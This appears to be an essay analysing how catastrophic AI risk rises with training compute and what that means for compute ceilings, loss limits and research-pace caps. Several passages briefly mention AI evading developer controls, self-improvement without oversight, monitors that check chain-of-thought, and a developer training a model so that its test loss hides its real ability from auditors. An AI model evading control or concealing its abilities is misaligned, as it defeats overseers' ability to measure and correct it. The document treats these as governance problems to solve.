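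Loss of control is harder to classify because it may depend on a feedback loop that the other dangers lack, and many people who worry about it think its probability is much higher than 2%. Someone who agrees with them should expect a curve more like the example with one large danger.

### Weighing the dangers by severity

R counts every catastrophe equally, whether it kills ten million people or everyone. To include severity, as Koessler and colleagues do in their definition of risk, we can multiply each danger's probability by the harm h_i it would cause and add the results:

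H(x) = h_1 s_1 p_1(x) + h_2 s_2 p_2(x) + … + h_n s_n p_n(x)

In the staggered example, every danger has a full probability of 2%. Suppose four of the dangers would each kill ten million people, and the one at 10^27 would kill all eight billion. At full probability, the four smaller dangers account for 800,000 expected deaths and the extinction danger for 160 million, or 99.5% of the total. The probability of catastrophe still climbs in an almost straight line, but nearly all the increase in expected deaths comes in one sharp rise at 10^27.

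With these numbers, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction would contribute as many expected deaths as the other four dangers combined. Some people would give extinction even more weight because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, and in their view the shapes of the smaller dangers' risk curves hardly matter.

This makes the curve depend on the danger we know least about. We can study past cyberattacks and pandemics, but AI has never taken control from people. There could also be several routes to extinction, each with a sharp threshold at a different amount of compute. Expected deaths would then rise in stages too.

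Combining all the dangers into one expected value is also optional. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold can instead consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity. A regulator could accept one probability for a disaster that kills a thousand people and a far lower one for a disaster that kills everyone. Each kind of harm would then have its own curve, so a sudden jump in one would be visible even if another rose steadily.

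### Smooth forecasts of a sharp danger

Risk can also look gradual when there is only one danger and its threshold is sharp, because a forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold is averages over the places it might be.

The result can be almost identical to a truly gradual curve. For example, a single danger might appear all at once, with its full probability of 9.6%, at some compute threshold. The forecaster might think this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^25.25 and 10^27.75 FLOP on a log scale.

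| Training compute (FLOP) | Actual risk from five staggered dangers | Forecast for one sharp danger at an unknown point |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^26 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 10^26.5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10^27 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 10^27.5 | 8.7% | 8.6% |

Nobody could tell from the forecast alone which world they were in. In the world with one sharp danger, the true risk is zero on one side of some point and 9.6% on the other, and it never equals any value in the right-hand column.

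Averaging experts' opinions has the same effect. If ten experts are each certain of a sharp threshold but put it at ten different amounts of compute, their average risk estimate rises in ten small steps. A survey could therefore produce a fairly smooth curve even though none of the experts believes that risk rises smoothly.

Some writers assume that danger grows smoothly. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) supposes that danger doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index, because METR's time horizon used to double over about the same interval. ptd calls this assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate" but uses it to compare possible AI disasters with Chernobyl, which caused $700 billion in damage. ptd starts from the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3–6 billion when the strongest public model scored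 169. Under this assumption, danger would grow about 150-fold between 169 and 205 points, turning a loss of that size into one of $440–880 billion.

If "danger" means a probability, it can't keep doubling forever. A risk of 1% would pass 100% after seven doublings, so the curve has to flatten. The lower end of a logistic curve grows exponentially, and if it doubles every five points there, the curve takes about 32 points to rise from 10% to 90% of its full height, or a little over two years at the recent pace of 14 points a year. ptd's assumption therefore implies a broad rise, but METR's data can't confirm it, because task length could grow steadily while success at a particular attack comes suddenly.

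Testing models directly can show whether a danger grows gradually or appears sharply at an unknown level of compute. Suppose a reliable test showed that a model trained with 10^26.5 FLOP was still below a single sharp threshold. The forecaster would lower the risk at that level from 4.8% to zero and spread the whole 9.6% over the remaining range, making the forecast above 10^26.5 twice as steep. If the five dangers instead arrived at staggered levels of compute, the same testing would show that two had already arrived and a third was arriving, and the forecast for larger runs would stay about as steep as it was.

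The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that a model trained with 10^26.5 FLOP has crossed the sharp threshold. If people use the model long enough that any catastrophe would have happened by then, and none has, this chance falls only to 47%, because even a model that had crossed the threshold would cause no catastrophe 90% of the time.

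## What each shape of risk implies for a single compute ceiling

A ceiling prevents some risk and gives up some benefit, so choosing a ceiling requires measuring both in the same unit. Suppose someone would accept at most five extra percentage points of catastrophic risk for the benefits of ten times as much training compute. For that person, the benefits are worth five points per tenfold increase. Let B(x) be the total benefit in these units, where x is again the logarithm of compute, and let R(x) be the combined risk from all dangers at a fixed date. If developers will train right up to the ceiling, the best ceiling is the x that maximizes B(x) − R(x).

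### One sharp step

Suppose that risk is negligible up to 10^27 FLOP and jumps by 20 points there, and that nobody could afford a run above 10^29. Removing a ceiling just below 10^27 would then allow two more orders of magnitude of compute but add 20 points of risk. That ceiling is therefore best for anyone who values the benefits of each order of magnitude at less than 10 points of risk. Someone who values them at one point would choose the same ceiling as someone who values them at five.

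The two people would still nearly agree on a ceiling if risk rose steeply instead of in a single step. If the rise is half an order of magnitude wide and centred on 10^27, the first person's best ceiling is about 10^26.4 and the second's is 10^26.6, only 1.5 times as much compute.

Experiments about climate change suggest that a sharp threshold also helps people keep an agreement when they know where it is. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. In one version, everyone also lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Eight of ten groups reached that target, and 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In another version, the target was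 a random number between 100 and 200, which the students learned only afterwards. Nine of ten groups missed it, and only 18% of students kept their pledges.

The incentives explain the difference. A student whose last five expensive chips bring the total to 150 spends €5 to avoid losing €15. When the target is random, an expensive chip still costs €1 but lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. Including the payout, the chip is worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group, so each student would rather someone else bought it.

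According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups can still cooperate when they don't know how bad crossing a threshold would be, but not when they don't know where it is. Even a rough idea of the location may not be enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game in which groups had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when the threshold was known and 42% when it was uncertain. A mid-game warning that narrowed the range to within 30% of its midpoint didn't help. Narrowing it to within 10% raised the chance to 61%, though with ten groups per version this could be luck. Nobody can locate an AI danger threshold anywhere near that precisely.

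### A smooth rise

Now suppose that risk is 1% at 10^26 FLOP and grows as the square root of compute:

R = 1% × (C / 10^26)^0.5

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the risk, R, by about 3.2, so R curves upwards when plotted against orders of magnitude of compute. It rises at a rate of 0.5 × ln 10 × R, or about 1.15R, per order of magnitude. If the benefits of each order of magnitude are worth five percentage points of risk, more scale is worth having until 1.15R equals five points, which happens when R is 4.3%, at about 10^27.3 FLOP. If the benefits are worth half as much, the best ceiling is a quarter of that compute, about 10^26.7 FLOP, where R is 2.2%.

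The table shows the net gain, in percentage points, from setting the ceiling at each level instead of at 10^26.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Risk | Net gain if benefits are worth 5 points | Net gain if they are worth 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26.7 | 2.2% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 10^27 | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 10^27.3 | 4.5% | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| 10^27.5 | 5.6% | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| 10^28 | 10.0% | 1.0 | −4.0 |
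| 10^28.5 | 17.8% | −4.3 | −10.5 |

The ceiling of 10^27.3 depends on how much risk someone will accept for more capable AI, not on any change in the models at that point. People can disagree about how much risk to accept without either side being wrong about the facts. The best ceiling on this curve grows as the square of the benefit, so the two people with values of one and five points, who almost agreed on a ceiling for the steep slope, would now choose ceilings 25 times apart.

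On this curve, values determine the acceptable risk, and the evidence determines how much compute produces that risk. If the risk at 10^26 were 3% instead of 1%, someone who thinks a tenfold increase in compute is worth five percentage points of risk should still stop at a risk of 4.3%, but would now reach it at 10^26.3 instead of 10^27.3. Keeping the old ceiling would mean a risk of 13%.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much the acceptable risk can vary. In its model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, an illustrative figure. Society should keep using the AI until the expected loss of life from another year outweighs the extra growth. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, by which point the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If the gains from extra consumption shrink faster than this as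 people get richer, the acceptable total falls to 4% or 2%, depending on how much faster. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, society should never start using the AI under any of these assumptions. On the square-root curve, total risks of 33%, 4% and 2% correspond to about 10^29, 10^27.2 and 10^26.6 FLOP.

A regulator could cap the risk directly and let the permitted compute vary. But Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that every rule for slowing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. In Gan's main scenario, a company must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a cap and finish developing its final model within 30 months. Even if it spends all its compute on safety research, it needs at least 17 months to make that model safe enough. If the research is half as productive as expected, it needs 34 months and must either exceed the risk cap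 or miss the deadline. A compute ceiling avoids this kind of open-ended delay, but the regulator doesn't know how much risk it allows.

### When risk and benefit are both straight lines

If risk and benefit each rise by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in compute, no intermediate ceiling can be best. There should be no ceiling if benefits rise faster, because more compute is then always better, and the ceiling should be as low as possible if risk rises faster.

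The five staggered dangers in the earlier example come close to this. Their total risk rises by about four points per order of magnitude between 10^25.5 and 10^27.5 FLOP. Within that range, a modest difference in values leads to opposite policies. Someone who would accept up to five points of added risk for each order of magnitude should want no ceiling, while someone who would accept only 2.5 should want the lowest ceiling available.

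A single cliff at an unknown place can have the same result. The earlier forecaster thought that a step of 9.6 points was equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^25.25 and 10^27.75 FLOP, so the expected risk rises by 3.8 points per order of magnitude across that range. A ceiling in the middle, at 10^26.5, is optimal only for someone whose benefits rise at exactly that rate, and for them every other ceiling in the range is equally good. So believing in a cliff doesn't by itself justify a ceiling near the best guess of where it is.

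### Several steps

If risk rises in several sharp steps, there is a locally best ceiling just below each step. Suppose risk jumps by 4 points at 10^26 FLOP and by another 12 at 10^27.5 FLOP, and developers could afford up to 10^29 FLOP. The table gives benefit minus risk for the three sensible options, counting benefits from 10^25 FLOP upward.

| Value of an order of magnitude | Ceiling just below 10^26 | Ceiling just below 10^27.5 | No ceiling |
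|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | **2.0** | 1.0 | −8.0 |
| 2.6 points | **2.6** | 2.5 | −5.6 |
| 2.8 points | 2.8 | **3.0** | −4.8 |
| 5 points | 5.0 | **8.5** | 4.0 |
| 9 points | 9.0 | 18.5 | **20.0** |

A small change in values, from 2.6 to 2.8 points, raises the best ceiling about 32-fold, so people who almost agree may want very different ceilings. Between 2.8 and 5 points, the best ceiling stays the same, so people whose values differ a lot may still want the same one.

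Steps in risk also make splitting the difference a bad idea. Suppose one negotiator values each order of magnitude of compute at 2.6 points and another values it at 5. The first wants a ceiling just below 10^26, the second wants one just below 10^27.5, and they settle on 10^26.75. They bear all the added risk of the first step but get only half of the benefits between the two steps. The compromise is worth 0.6 points to the first negotiator and 4.8 to the second, so each would have done better by accepting the other's ceiling. On a smooth curve, a compromise usually gives both sides something.

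### Separate limits

When risk jumps at different amounts of compute for different kinds of model, a regulator can set a separate limit for each. A model trained on DNA sequences might become dangerous at 10^23.5 FLOP and a general model at 10^27. A single ceiling of 10^23 would prevent the first danger but also ban general models thousands of times too small to cause the second. A ceiling just below 10^27 would allow DNA models with about 3,000 times the dangerous amount of compute. The 2023 US executive order on AI used separate reporting thresholds for the two types, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes.

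Separate limits work less well when the same general model poses several dangers. If hacking becomes dangerous at 10^25.5 and biological help at 10^27, a ceiling of 10^26 is too loose for hacking and stricter than biology requires. But a training run has only one compute total, so if each danger has its own limit, the lowest one applies. The higher limit matters only if a developer can deal with the first danger in some other way, such as by keeping the model away from untrusted users. A regulator could then let a run pass the hacking limit once the developer shows that its protections work, while keeping the biological limit in force.

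Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators used to limit the risks of a rocket launch from explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure to 30 in a million each. They replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with risks of 40, 5 and 5 in a million would have failed the old test despite being safer overall than one with risks of 30 each, which would have passed. The combined limit lets a company reduce whichever danger is cheapest to reduce, but it requires someone to estimate all the dangers on one scale, which is much harder for AI than for rockets.

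### Whether a line on a slope is arbitrary

A common objection to a chosen ceiling is that it is arbitrary. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is safe enough, one more FLOP surely can't make it dangerous. The same reasoning applies to each further FLOP, so it would justify a run of any size. This is the sorites paradox, named after the question of how many grains make a heap. Friedman gives a legal version in *Mapping problems*. Light from a neighbour's window is not an assault and a megawatt laser beam is, but there are beams of every strength in between.

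The argument mistakenly treats a tiny increase in risk as no increase. On the square-root curve, one more FLOP at 10^27.3 adds about one chance in 10^29 of catastrophe. That is too little to worry about, but raising compute from 10^27.3 to 10^28 FLOP more than doubles the risk. The argument does show that nobody should defend a ceiling by claiming that models just above it are dangerous and models just below it are safe.

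Another response is to accept that risk rises continuously and drop the threshold. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* argues that rules about continuous quantities should use continuous functions. It cites US cocaine sentencing as a warning, since the mandatory minimum jumps from nothing at 499 grams to five years at 500. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, agrees that the law has to draw lines but says they need not have such dramatic effects. He prefers rules under which a small change in conduct leads to a small change in punishment.

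A compute ceiling already has a more gradual effect than those sentences do, because the benefit a developer loses grows smoothly with the size of the run it had planned. A developer who wants to train 1% above the ceiling can make the run 1% smaller and lose almost nothing. One who wanted twice the permitted compute gives up only 0.3 orders of magnitude, worth 1.5 points in the main example.

Regulators could make the system smoother still by requiring more security and testing as runs get larger. They could also charge developers for the expected harm from each extra unit of compute, which in theory would make them stop at the same point as a ceiling would. But regulators would have to know the risk curve to set the charge, and the money couldn't compensate anyone for an extinction. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) raises a more general doubt about graded rules. Giving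 a case 60% of the treatment because it is 60% of the way to the clear case requires ranking cases by degree, which the paper argues is generally impossible. This doubt applies to AI because training runs are hard to rank by danger, even though they are easy to rank by compute.

The argument for drawing a line is that it helps people act together. In *Three views of two degrees*, Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) ask why so many governments adopted 2°C as the limit for global warming. The number began as a marginal remark by the economist William Nordhaus in the 1970s. Later supporters described it as the edge of catastrophe or as the best balance of costs and benefits, but Jaeger and Jaeger find neither argument convincing for exactly two degrees. They see it as a focal point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. They compare it to speed limits. Many European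 cities chose 50 kilometres per hour because it is a round number between speeds that would make driving pointless and speeds that would make it too dangerous. A limit of 47 or 53 would have worked about as well, but drivers are safer when they all follow the same one.

A compute ceiling can work the same way. Everyone knows where the line is, and rival countries can check each other's totals without agreeing on how dangerous any model is. On a smooth curve, choosing a round number reduces net benefit only slightly. In the main example, a ceiling of 10^27 instead of 10^27.3 lowers it by about 0.2 points.

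Cohere, an AI company, raises a better objection. It says that thresholds succeed in fields such as medicine and aviation because what they measure has a clear, well-evidenced link to the harm. For example, doctors use a cutoff for low birth weight. The exact cutoff is a choice, since a baby one gram above it is hardly safer than a baby one gram below, but it is useful because weight is a good guide to the baby's risk. Training compute is a worse guide to a model's danger, and developers can find ways to build stronger models under the limit. For this reason, *The problem with defining an AGI* accepts that credible bans need bright lines but proposes drawing them around abilities, such as copying itself or deceiving people. The objection supports choosing a better measure if one is available in time, but it doesn't show that regulators should avoid lines altogether.

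### Pressure to raise the line

However, a compute ceiling is harder to defend if risk rises smoothly than if it jumps at a known point. If everyone knew that catastrophe began at 10^27 FLOP, a company asking to use 10^27.2 would be refused. If risk rises smoothly, the company can truthfully say that the extra risk is small and that nothing special happens at the limit.

The company's first request for a higher ceiling looks harmless because the net-benefit curve is nearly flat around its peak, which is also why setting the ceiling at a round number loses little. Suppose the ceiling is at its best level of 10^27.3 and the regulator agrees to raise it by a factor of 1.6. Risk rises by 1.2 points and benefits by 1.0, a net loss of only about 0.1. After five such increases, the ceiling is about ten times higher and the net loss is 4.6 points.

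In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, only 33% of students kept their pledges when there was no threshold. The 2°C limit has also faced pressure, both to tighten it and to drop it. Hurlstone and colleagues note that within a year of agreeing on it in 2009, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead. Later, as warming approached 2°C, The New Republic reported that influential people wanted to scrap the target.

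Safe experience adds to the pressure to raise a ceiling. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests raising a threshold if models above it turn out not to be dangerous. This is sensible for the threshold it defends, which only decides which models to test. For a ceiling, the right response to a safe result depends on the suspected shape of the risk. For the forecaster who was sure of one cliff, a safe result at 10^26.5 doubles the slope of expected risk beyond that point, to 7.7 points per order of magnitude. If that forecaster thinks another order of magnitude of compute is worth five points of risk, they would have wanted no ceiling before the test and should now want to stop. A forecaster who wasn't sure there was a cliff could reasonably find the same result reassuring.

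Koessler and colleagues argue that setting risk limits in advance makes it harder for companies to decide later that whatever risk they are running is acceptable. The same approach could protect a compute ceiling. If the regulator publishes the acceptable level of risk and its estimate of how risk rises with compute alongside the ceiling, a company that wants a higher ceiling has to explain whether the risk level or the estimate should change, and why. Arguing that nothing special happens at the ceiling would not be enough, because the regulator never claimed that something did.

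## Limits that have been proposed and the shape of risk each assumes

Few people who propose limits on AI training also publish a risk estimate, but most give reasons, which suggest how they think risk rises with scale.

### Fixed ceilings

The idea of a worldwide ban above a fixed amount of compute goes back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed one based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has two thresholds. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither approval nor monitoring.

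MIRI's drafters chose a low ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because the dangerous scale is unknown and they think too high a threshold would do massive harm. They don't claim that models become dangerous at 10^24. By their figures, training the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The ceiling was therefore below the compute used to train models that people were already using without catastrophe. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI.

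This reasoning makes most sense if there is a very large rise in risk somewhere above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that crossing some point adds 50 percentage points of catastrophic risk, and that the point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^29 FLOP on a log scale. Expected risk then rises by 10 points per order of magnitude. Anyone who values the benefits of each order of magnitude at less than 10 points of risk should want the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. If crossing the point added only 10 points of risk, expected risk would rise by 2 points per order of magnitude, and someone who valued the benefits at 5 points would want no ceiling.

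These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for 10^24 depends more on how large the rise is than on how sharp it is. A steady rise of 10 points per order of magnitude would justify the same ceiling. MIRI also says even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, which implies it gives the benefits of larger models very little weight by comparison.

A fixed ceiling becomes weaker as methods improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which would need no approval, could match one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better methods, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. The drafters think research bans are normally a bad idea, but they fear that without these restrictions,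 consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Pause Button" that would stop any training run beyond a critical amount of compute, partly through limits built into the chips. They don't settle on a number, but they mention that other proposals often use 10^25 FLOP. They seem more inclined than MIRI to believe in a real danger threshold, since they cite an estimate that leading companies could cross "critical danger thresholds" as early as 2027 or 2028.

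They prefer a compute limit to tests for dangerous abilities because such tests can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of, but they do want to use broad tests of ability to adjust the limit. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer matches the best permitted model with only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator could lower the ceiling to 4 × 10^24, which would keep the permitted level of ability about the same without anyone having to identify when a particular danger appears.

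Until the regulator makes this correction, however, the developer can use the new method up to the old ceiling, which is like using 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise, and the margin would also have to cover this delay.

### Cut-offs that trigger duties

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model above this level matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models, and its preamble calls compute one relevant approximation of ability. Lawmakers did not claim that danger begins at 10^25. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can place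 the same duties on a smaller model. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can also change the figure without full approval from the European Parliament.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the US government about any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the cut-off was 10^23. The drafters described dangers including help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and AI that evades human control, but they didn't link these to the two cut-offs. The cut-offs would apply only until the Commerce Department set better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

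The thousandfold gap between the two numbers suggests that the drafters expected specialised biological models to become worrying at much smaller scales. Apart from that, both laws rest only on the assumption that models with more training compute tend to be more dangerous. A ceiling needs a much stronger assumption because its mistakes have worse consequences. Under these laws, a developer whose model is just below the danger point does some unnecessary testing and can then carry on.

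In a University of Oxford survey, 166 experts were divided on the role compute thresholds should play. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the term can refer to a limit above which training is banned or one above which developers must submit paperwork.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a US law that would also use 10^25 FLOP as its cut-off. The law would apply only to companies above that cut-off that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish the results, protect their systems and hire an independent evaluator. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argues that risk will keep rising as AI becomes more capable, and its argument doesn't depend on a jump in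 risk at 10^25 FLOP.

Officials therefore use compute to choose which models to examine, then judge the risk itself. A draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress sets a more specific test for that risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

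The bill requires strong evidence of danger, even though the harm need not be very large, which could be a problem if risk rises gradually. Suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people from 1.0% to 1.5%. That adds 50,000 expected deaths a year, but officials would struggle to call the danger imminent. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

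David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the bill covers too much. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and said the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November, he added that leading models use about 100 times as much (10^27 FLOP). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also argued that smaller companies would find the costs harder to absorb than rich ones.

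Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer covers only the most advanced models, and Kumar and Manning forecast that it will cover more than a hundred by the end of 2028. But if the bill keeps the June proposal's tests for company size, it won't apply to a start-up, however much compute it uses, until the company earns or spends a great deal. Some successful start-ups will reach that size, so "eventually" may be fair, but by then they should be able to afford the testing.

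A cut-off at Sacks's figure of 10^27 would also miss models that the law is meant to cover, since even the old cut-off of 10^26 would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A company's size may now be a better guide to whether it is at the frontier than the size of its largest training run.

### Successive limits on loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for limits that developers would lift one at a time. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

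The plan fits Pachocki's view that transformative abilities arrive at particular levels of loss. He hasn't said where the first limit should be. If developers set it at 0.70, the top of the range where he expects more such abilities, OpenAI could reach it in about two and a half months, starting from its internal model's loss and improving at the pace METR measured for 2026.

A loss limit has an advantage over a compute ceiling because it accounts for gains in training efficiency. If pretraining methods become three times as efficient, a compute ceiling allows a stronger model than before, but a loss limit still stops developers at the same quality of prediction. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks perplexity is better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

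Loss is harder to compare between companies, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes its loss per token lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit of 0.80 would allow the first model and ban the second. Regulators could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in a shared test text. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

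Developers could also make a capable model's loss misleadingly high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, think auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

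In a subtler version, a developer trains a model to give a probability of 10^−30 to a token that makes up one in every thousand tokens of the test text. Each appearance of the token adds about 69 to the total loss, so the average loss per token rises by about 0.07. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model, but the developer's model would lose almost no useful ability. Auditors could look for this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to bring out any hidden ability.

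A larger problem is that loss limits don't cover reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for a developer to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That researcher could probably build even smarter AI without breaking the loss limit.

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan argues for a wider set of measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and such self-improvement doesn't begin at any particular level of loss. A loss limit would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be the less safe way to make progress if Kaplan's early evidence that stronger pretrained models behave better holds up.

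Some of the other measures could come closer to what Kaplan wants to control. In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. A limit on the share of research that AI leads, for instance, would apply directly to the feedback loop. But the more measures there are, the more often a model will exceed one limit but not another, and someone has to decide what happens then.

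### Progress that builds up behind a limit

While a limit is in force, developers can keep looking for better methods without using them in a large training run. Larsen and colleagues worry that this unused progress could leak or be stolen, or that a company could use it all at once when the limit ends. The AI Futures Project calls this build-up an overhang.

If efficiency triples each year and the compute that developers can afford grows fivefold, then after two years behind a limit, developers could make the equivalent of a 225-fold increase in compute in a single training run. That is about 2.4 orders of magnitude, enough to cross a rise in risk that is spread over two orders of magnitude. Regulators could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps, if they still controlled it.

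Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, as MIRI's agreement does.

A temporary limit also raises the question of when to lift it. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If he is right, a strict milestone could make a temporary limit permanent, while a vague one would let developers declare success whenever they wanted to continue. Outsiders could at least test Pachocki's example by checking whether a new monitor catches misbehaviour that researchers have planted in a model.

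### Limits on the pace of research

Some proposals limit how fast developers can advance without capping how far they can go. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift some of their compute from making AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. Each company would log and classify the work its chips do, then publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them.

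| Use of compute | Example company now | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves abilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up stronger rules. The cap can work without anyone knowing where danger begins, because it slows every developer wherever they are on the risk curve.

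In the earlier model of research, a large cut in compute causes a smaller cut in research effort. Reducing research's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of its former research compute. If labour and experiments matter equally and labour stays the same, total research effort falls by only about half. It would fall further if much of the labour came from AI running on the same chips. The effect would fade as the company bought more chips. If its total supply doubled each year, 15% of it would equal today's 64% after just over two years, so a lasting slowdown would need a falling cap.

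Auditors would also have to tell capabilities research from safety research, and much work is both. Larsen and Dean count as capabilities research anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Lifland and colleagues suggested another solution in August. Companies would, for example, use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave only 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company would gain little by hiding capabilities research there, because rivals could copy anything useful.

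The same post includes an option aimed at self-improvement. Companies could use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. Each generation of AI could still help build the next, but the delay would give people more time to notice a model's faults before it worked on its successor.

Lifland and colleagues would prefer to cap risk directly, if regulators could run such a system well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could choose the cheapest way to become safer, including less efficient but safer methods. But a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% in a year, more than the total that MIRI considers unacceptable. The two groups want similar kinds of caution, but they would differ widely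 in how much risk to allow even if they agreed on the risk curve.

### How the proposals fare under each risk curve

| Type of limit | Smooth rise | One cliff at an unknown point | Several cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute ceiling | Sets a chosen level of risk | Works only if it lies below the cliff | Prevents only the dangers above it |
| Cut-off for tests and other duties | Works if tests can measure the rise | Works if tests catch the danger in time | Needs suitable tests for each danger |
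| Successive limits | Give safety work time to catch up | Work if a stop comes before the cliff and oversight improves there | Give developers a chance to prepare for each cliff |
| Cap on research compute | Slows the climb | Delays the cliff | Gives more time between cliffs |

Risk is hardest to limit if it jumps sharply at a single, unknown level of compute. A very low compute ceiling like MIRI's is the most reliable protection against such a jump, as long as improvements in method don't move the jump below the ceiling, but it is also the most burdensome. Testing requirements are less burdensome and may be enough for misuse, because a developer can test a finished model before criminals get access to it. They work less well for loss of control, since a model could cause trouble inside the company while people are still testing it.

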